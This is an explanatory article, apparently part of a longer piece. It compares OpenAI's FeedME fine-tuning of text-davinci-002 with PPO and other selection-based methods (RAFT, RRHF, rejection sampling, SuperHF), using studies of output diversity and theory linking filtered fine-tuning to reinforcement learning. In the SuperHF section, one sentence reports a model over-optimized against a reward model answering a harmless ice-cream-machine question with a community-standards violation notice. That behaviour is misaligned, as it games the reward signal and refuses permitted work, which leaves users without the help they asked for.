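In a more telling test, the team generated 64 summaries with text-davinci-001 and used a reward model to choose the best. The chosen summaries beat those from all the fine-tuning methods. This means the FeedME model could already write better summaries than it usually did, and a reward model could identify them. PPO training is meant to build that kind of selection into the model itself, but the experiment included no PPO model, so it doesn't show how well that would have worked.

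None of these comparisons isolates the effect of PPO. OpenAI warned in its model index that "different engines using the same training methodology might be trained on different data", because it used the best data sets available at the time. There is little reason to assume that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which used different methods and were released eight months apart, shared their data. text-davinci-003 may have been trained on more demonstrations, better ones, or ones that included more poems, and it may have started from a different model. Any of these could explain a difference that looks like an effect of reinforcement learning.

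### Controlled studies of output diversity

Researchers have since avoided this problem by using models whose developers release a version after each stage of training. Models still commonly favour particular numbers when asked for a random one. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability of every integer for 15 base models and their fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning made the distribution less even in all 15. Before fine-tuning, one of Google's Gemma models had a nearly even distribution over 1 to 30; afterwards, it chose 17 with a probability that rounds to 100%. The favourite numbers differed between models, much as text-davinci-002's changed with the wording of the prompt.

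Three other studies separate supervised fine-tuning from the preference training that follows it. In that second stage, all three use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to choose among options with stated probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. They measured the share of answers that would have to change to match those probabilities. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had models play hide and seek against a program that knew their probabilities and searched the most likely place. A model's score was its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses, so predictable models did badly. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much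 the meaning of answers varied across 15 tasks, for two lines of models that the developers of Olmo 3 had trained on different data.

| Study and measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues: error (lower is better) | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |
| West and Potts: hide-and-seek score, smaller model | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 |
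| Karouzos and colleagues: variety kept, Instruct line | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Karouzos and colleagues: variety kept, Think line | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone caused a substantial loss in every row, so text-davinci-002's collapse can be explained without reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues found the same in a Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning. Its error rose from 0.20 to 0.45. They also scaled up and down the weight changes that supervised fine-tuning made to the OLMo-2 model, and larger changes produced larger errors. But in three of the four rows, DPO caused considerably more loss. text-davinci-003's more even spread on the "97" prompt is therefore unusual for a model with further preference training, and may reflect its data more than any general advantage of PPO.

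The exception, the Think line, is the most informative case for FeedME. Its supervised data consisted of answers from two other models, and it lost 62% of its variety at that stage. The Instruct line, whose data came from more sources, had lost 38% by the same point, even though its training started from the narrowed Think model. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the data matters as well as the method. FeedME's samples also came from other models, so a narrow set of samples could have caused the collapse in text-davinci-002.

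The Think results are also evidence against the KL penalty being the main safeguard of variety. Variety rose slightly during the line's final reinforcement learning, which had no such penalty. However, its rewards came from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct, and training against a model of human preferences may affect variety differently.

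## Fine-tuning on selected answers before and after FeedME

Methods that fine-tune a language model on example answers, including FeedME, differ in where the answers come from and how they are selected. FeedME used answers from both labelers and models, and labelers selected among the models' answers. Earlier methods mostly used human-written answers with no selection step. In later methods, models usually generate the answers, and a reward model or an automatic check selects among them.

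### Instruction tuning before FeedME

FLAN and T0, two collections of training data from 2021, consist of existing academic language tasks with written instructions. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF, that training on many such tasks improved models' performance on tasks they had not seen. The answers came from the academic data sets, and nobody rated them for this purpose.

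Ouyang and colleagues compared this approach with their own. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on about a million examples from each collection. Labelers then compared the resulting models' answers with those of the SFT baseline, which was trained on demonstrations for only about 13,000 prompts. A win rate of 50% would mean a model did as well as the baseline.

| Model | Win rate against the SFT baseline |
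|---|---|
| PPO models (InstructGPT) | 73.4% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 29.8% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 26.8% ± 2 |

The small set of demonstrations did better largely because it resembled what customers asked for. Classification and question answering, which are common in academic data sets, made up about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test also favoured OpenAI's data because the test prompts came from the same source as many of the training prompts.

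FeedME was not in this comparison, so its win rate against the same baseline is unknown.

### Reward models and repeated sampling

Most of the methods most similar to FeedME use a reward model instead of human scores. Many also repeat the process, using each improved model to generate the next set of samples.

Expert iteration is a simple form of this cycle. A model writes several answers to each prompt, a filter keeps the good ones, and developers fine-tune the model on them and start again. Uesato and colleagues used it for math word problems in 2022. According to *Agent Q* (2024), the filter in such methods can be a reward model or a verifier, which checks whether an answer is correct.

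In *RAFT* (short for "Reward rAnked FineTuning"), Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) had the current model write a fixed number of answers to each prompt, up to 32, and fine-tuned it on the one with the highest reward. Every prompt therefore supplies an example, even if none of its answers would have earned a 7 from a labeler, so the model may be trained on poor answers.

The team tested RAFT on Meta's LLaMA-7B with an Anthropic data set of human preferences. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers gave an average reward of 0.77. Starting from that model, PPO reached 2.08 and RAFT 2.29. People who compared answers to 100 prompts preferred RAFT's in 66 cases and PPO's in 14, with 20 ties. The result was closer against a PPO model with a weaker KL penalty, at 44 to 32. Because of memory limits, the team trained only a small set of added weights under PPO but updated the whole model under RAFT,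 so the comparison may understate what PPO can do.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether a model learns more from its own samples or from another model's. GPT-Neo-2.7B, a smaller model, reached a reward of 0.21 after training on its own best answers and 0.74 after training on LLaMA-7B's. FeedME's use of samples from other models is therefore not necessarily a weakness if those models are good.

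Like FeedME, RRHF takes answers from several sources. A reward model scores them, and a ranking loss trains the language model to give better answers a higher probability than worse ones, so RRHF can learn from answers that FeedME would discard.

Rejection sampling means generating many answers, scoring them with a reward model and fine-tuning on the best. Lambert lists Llama 2 Chat, Meta's 2023 chat model, among the systems that used it, and recommends at least 10 to 30 answers per prompt. Developers can keep the best answer to each prompt or the best answers across all prompts. The second method favours easy prompts, and FeedME's fixed threshold probably does too.

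| Method | Who wrote the answers | Who or what selected them | Fresh samples each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN and T0 | Mostly people | Nobody | No |
| SFT on demonstrations | Labelers | Nobody | No |
| FeedME | Labelers and earlier models | Labelers, for the models' answers | Not disclosed |
| Expert iteration | The model in training | A reward model or an automatic check | Yes |
| RAFT | Usually the model in training | A reward model | Yes |
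| RRHF | Several sources | A reward model | Usually not |
| Rejection sampling | The current model | A reward model | Optional |

### The SuperHF experiments

Mukobi and colleagues built their "FeedME" model, which learned from the preferred answers in pairs, for tests of SuperHF, a method of their own. They started from LLaMA-7B and compared the result with several other models built on it:

- "Instruct" learned from 12,379 demonstrations.
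- Best-of-16 wrote 16 answers to each prompt and returned the one that a reward model scored highest, without further training.
- The RLHF models learned through PPO.
- The SuperHF models repeatedly learned from the best of 16 fresh answers, as in RAFT, but with a KL penalty.
- Alpaca, a model from another team, learned from answers written by GPT-3.5.

The team trained RLHF and SuperHF models from three starting points: LLaMA itself, "FeedME" and Instruct. A reward model not used in their training then scored the models' answers to about 1,000 new prompts.

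"FeedME" scored higher than Instruct, as expected, since the reward model had learned from similar preference data. But it was a worse starting point for RLHF and SuperHF, which improved its score only slightly. They improved Instruct's score so much that both resulting models clearly beat best-of-16. Best-of-16 beat some of the models that started from LLaMA or "FeedME". SuperHF beat RLHF by a wide margin when both started from Instruct.

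Most of the models did not differ significantly on tests of general knowledge, common sense and safety. Alpaca did somewhat better, especially on safety.

The team also asked GPT-4 to choose between pairs of answers from eight of the models, which did not include best-of-16. "FeedME" had the following results:

| Opponent | GPT-4 preferred "FeedME" |
|---|---|
| Instruct | 36.4% |
| LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning | 38.9% |
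| Alpaca | 42.1% |
| SuperHF, from LLaMA | 50.0% |
| RLHF, from LLaMA | 59.3% |
| RLHF, from Instruct | 71.4% |
| SuperHF, from Instruct | 71.4% |

These percentages are too imprecise to rank the models. The team made 640 comparisons across 28 pairs of models, or about 23 per pair, which gives a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. Ratings that combined all the comparisons ranked SuperHF from Instruct first. "FeedME", Instruct and Alpaca were competitive, while both RLHF models did much worse.

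In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on preferred answers made a model worse. Mukobi and colleagues trained Alpaca on 8,192 such answers, and its rating, based on GPT-4's choices, fell from 1508 to 1312. With a gap that size, GPT-4 would prefer the original model about three times in four. The researchers suggest that most of the preferred answers were better than the rejected ones but still quite bad, and that heavy filtering for the best of them might help. OpenAI's threshold of 7 out of 7 is close to that kind of filtering.

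The pairwise filter is much weaker than OpenAI's. Suppose labelers would give a 7 to one answer in ten. If two answers are drawn at random, there is an 81% chance that neither deserves a 7, so at least 81% of the winners would fail OpenAI's filter. With 16 answers and a perfect judge, about 19% would fail. The SuperHF results are therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's models, which also learned from demonstrations.

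SuperHF achieved higher rewards when the team sampled answers and updated the model one prompt at a time than when they generated and filtered answers to many prompts before updating. FeedME's fixed data set may have had a similar disadvantage.

Repeated training against a reward model can produce answers that a human labeler would be unlikely to give a 7. Without the KL penalty, one SuperHF model answered a question about how an ice cream machine works with a notice that the conversation violated community standards.

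### Filtered fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

The match between filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning described earlier holds only for a single small step on samples from the current model. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make a weaker claim that covers a whole training run. The reward *R(y)* is again 1 if an answer passes the filter and 0 if it fails. If π<sub>ref</sub> is the model that wrote the samples, the expected reward of the model in training satisfies

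$$J(\theta) = E_{y\sim\pi_{ref}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}\,R(y)\right] \;\geq\; E_{y\sim\pi_{ref}}\big[R(y)\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The expression in the middle reweights the old samples to estimate how often the new model's answers would pass. The inequality follows from *z* ≥ 1 + log *z*, where *z* is the ratio of the two probabilities. Again, answers that failed the filter drop out of the right-hand side, so supervised fine-tuning on the answers that passed raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

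The argument has several conditions:

- The samples come from π<sub>ref</sub>, which can be a model or a person.
- The model in training gives only answers that π<sub>ref</sub> could also have given.
- Training starts from π<sub>ref</sub>, or from a model that has learned to imitate all of its answers, including the bad ones.

At that starting point every ratio is 1 and the bound is exact, but it becomes looser as the model changes. The two sides of the rule differ by 0.31 if an answer becomes twice as likely as it was under π<sub>ref</sub>, and by 6.7 if it becomes ten times as likely.

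FeedME fits these conditions poorly. Its samples probably came mostly or entirely from fine-tuned models, yet text-davinci-002 started from a base model. OpenAI did not mention training the base model on the unfiltered samples first. The bound was therefore probably loose from the start, and raising a loose bound doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward.

Even when the conditions hold, one round of filtering can fall short of the best behaviour, as the worked example with answers A, B and C showed. Qin and Springenberg give a simpler example with two levers, where the left succeeds half the time and the right always succeeds. A model that imitates a random player's successes pulls the right lever only two-thirds of the time and succeeds five times out of six.

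A second round with new pulls would raise its success rate to 90%, and a third to about 94%. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly argues that a language model trained without negative examples stays close to the source of its data, which limits its progress until developers draw new samples.

Qin and Springenberg also suggest using more of the information in the ratings. They show that sampling examples in proportion to their quality gives a tighter bound than treating all the accepted examples alike. In a simulated robot kitchen, this raised the score from 45.6 to 58.2. OpenAI could have tried something similar by giving answers rated 6 a smaller weight instead of dropping them.

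Their main proposal gives more weight to accepted answers that have become more probable under the model during training. With the same 1,000 training examples, this raised accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 56.7% to 66.7%, a difference of three problems out of 30. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later compared the technique with another modified form of SFT, and the other form did better.

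Reinforcement learning may also need less human data. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2026) investigated why training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning often works better than training directly on the same preferences. They found most support for the explanation that judging an answer can be easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple standard from relatively little data, and reinforcement learning then searches only among models that do well by that standard. If this is right, FeedME was at the greatest disadvantage on tasks where good answers are easy to recognize but hard to produce.

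Other comparisons are mixed. *RLSR* (2025) found that reinforcement learning outperformed SFT at following instructions, and *Agent Q* reports that fine-tuning on filtered samples tends to do worse than reinforcement learning, particularly in reasoning. But RAFT and SuperHF, which use supervised training on fresh samples, achieved higher rewards than PPO in their developers' tests. The evidence for using a reward model and fresh samples is therefore stronger than the evidence for using PPO.

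### Training recipes in 2026

In 2026, developers often combine the two methods by fine-tuning a model on selected samples before applying reinforcement learning. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, describes supervised fine-tuning as a common "cold start" that teaches basic skills before later training. The examples come either from stronger models or from repeated rounds of the model's own output.

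*CUA-Master* (2026) describes a recipe of this kind for models that operate computers. The developers collect records of completed tasks, keep those that pass verification and fine-tune a model on them. They repeat this, adding the new records to the old ones and starting from the same base model each time. They then apply reinforcement learning, with rewards based on whether the model completes its tasks. The supervised stage resembles the training of text-davinci-002, which also started from a base model and learned from selected output of earlier models.

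Automatic checks work well for tasks with a clear result. *UFT* (2025) explains that for reasoning problems, a model can write several solutions and developers can keep one that reaches the correct answer. A poem or a piece of advice has no such test, so developers still need people or models to judge it.

Models now write most of the answers in SFT data sets, according to Lambert, though developers still need human data in newer areas such as healthcare and law. The data sets have also grown. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about 300 million tokens of SFT data, and a year later Olmo 3 used about 20 billion for its reasoning models.

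The purpose of selection has also begun to change. OpenAI released its FeedME models as finished products, so it made sense to train them on the answers that labelers liked best. *TailSFT* (2026) instead selects data to improve the model's performance after later reinforcement learning, even if the model performs worse right after SFT.
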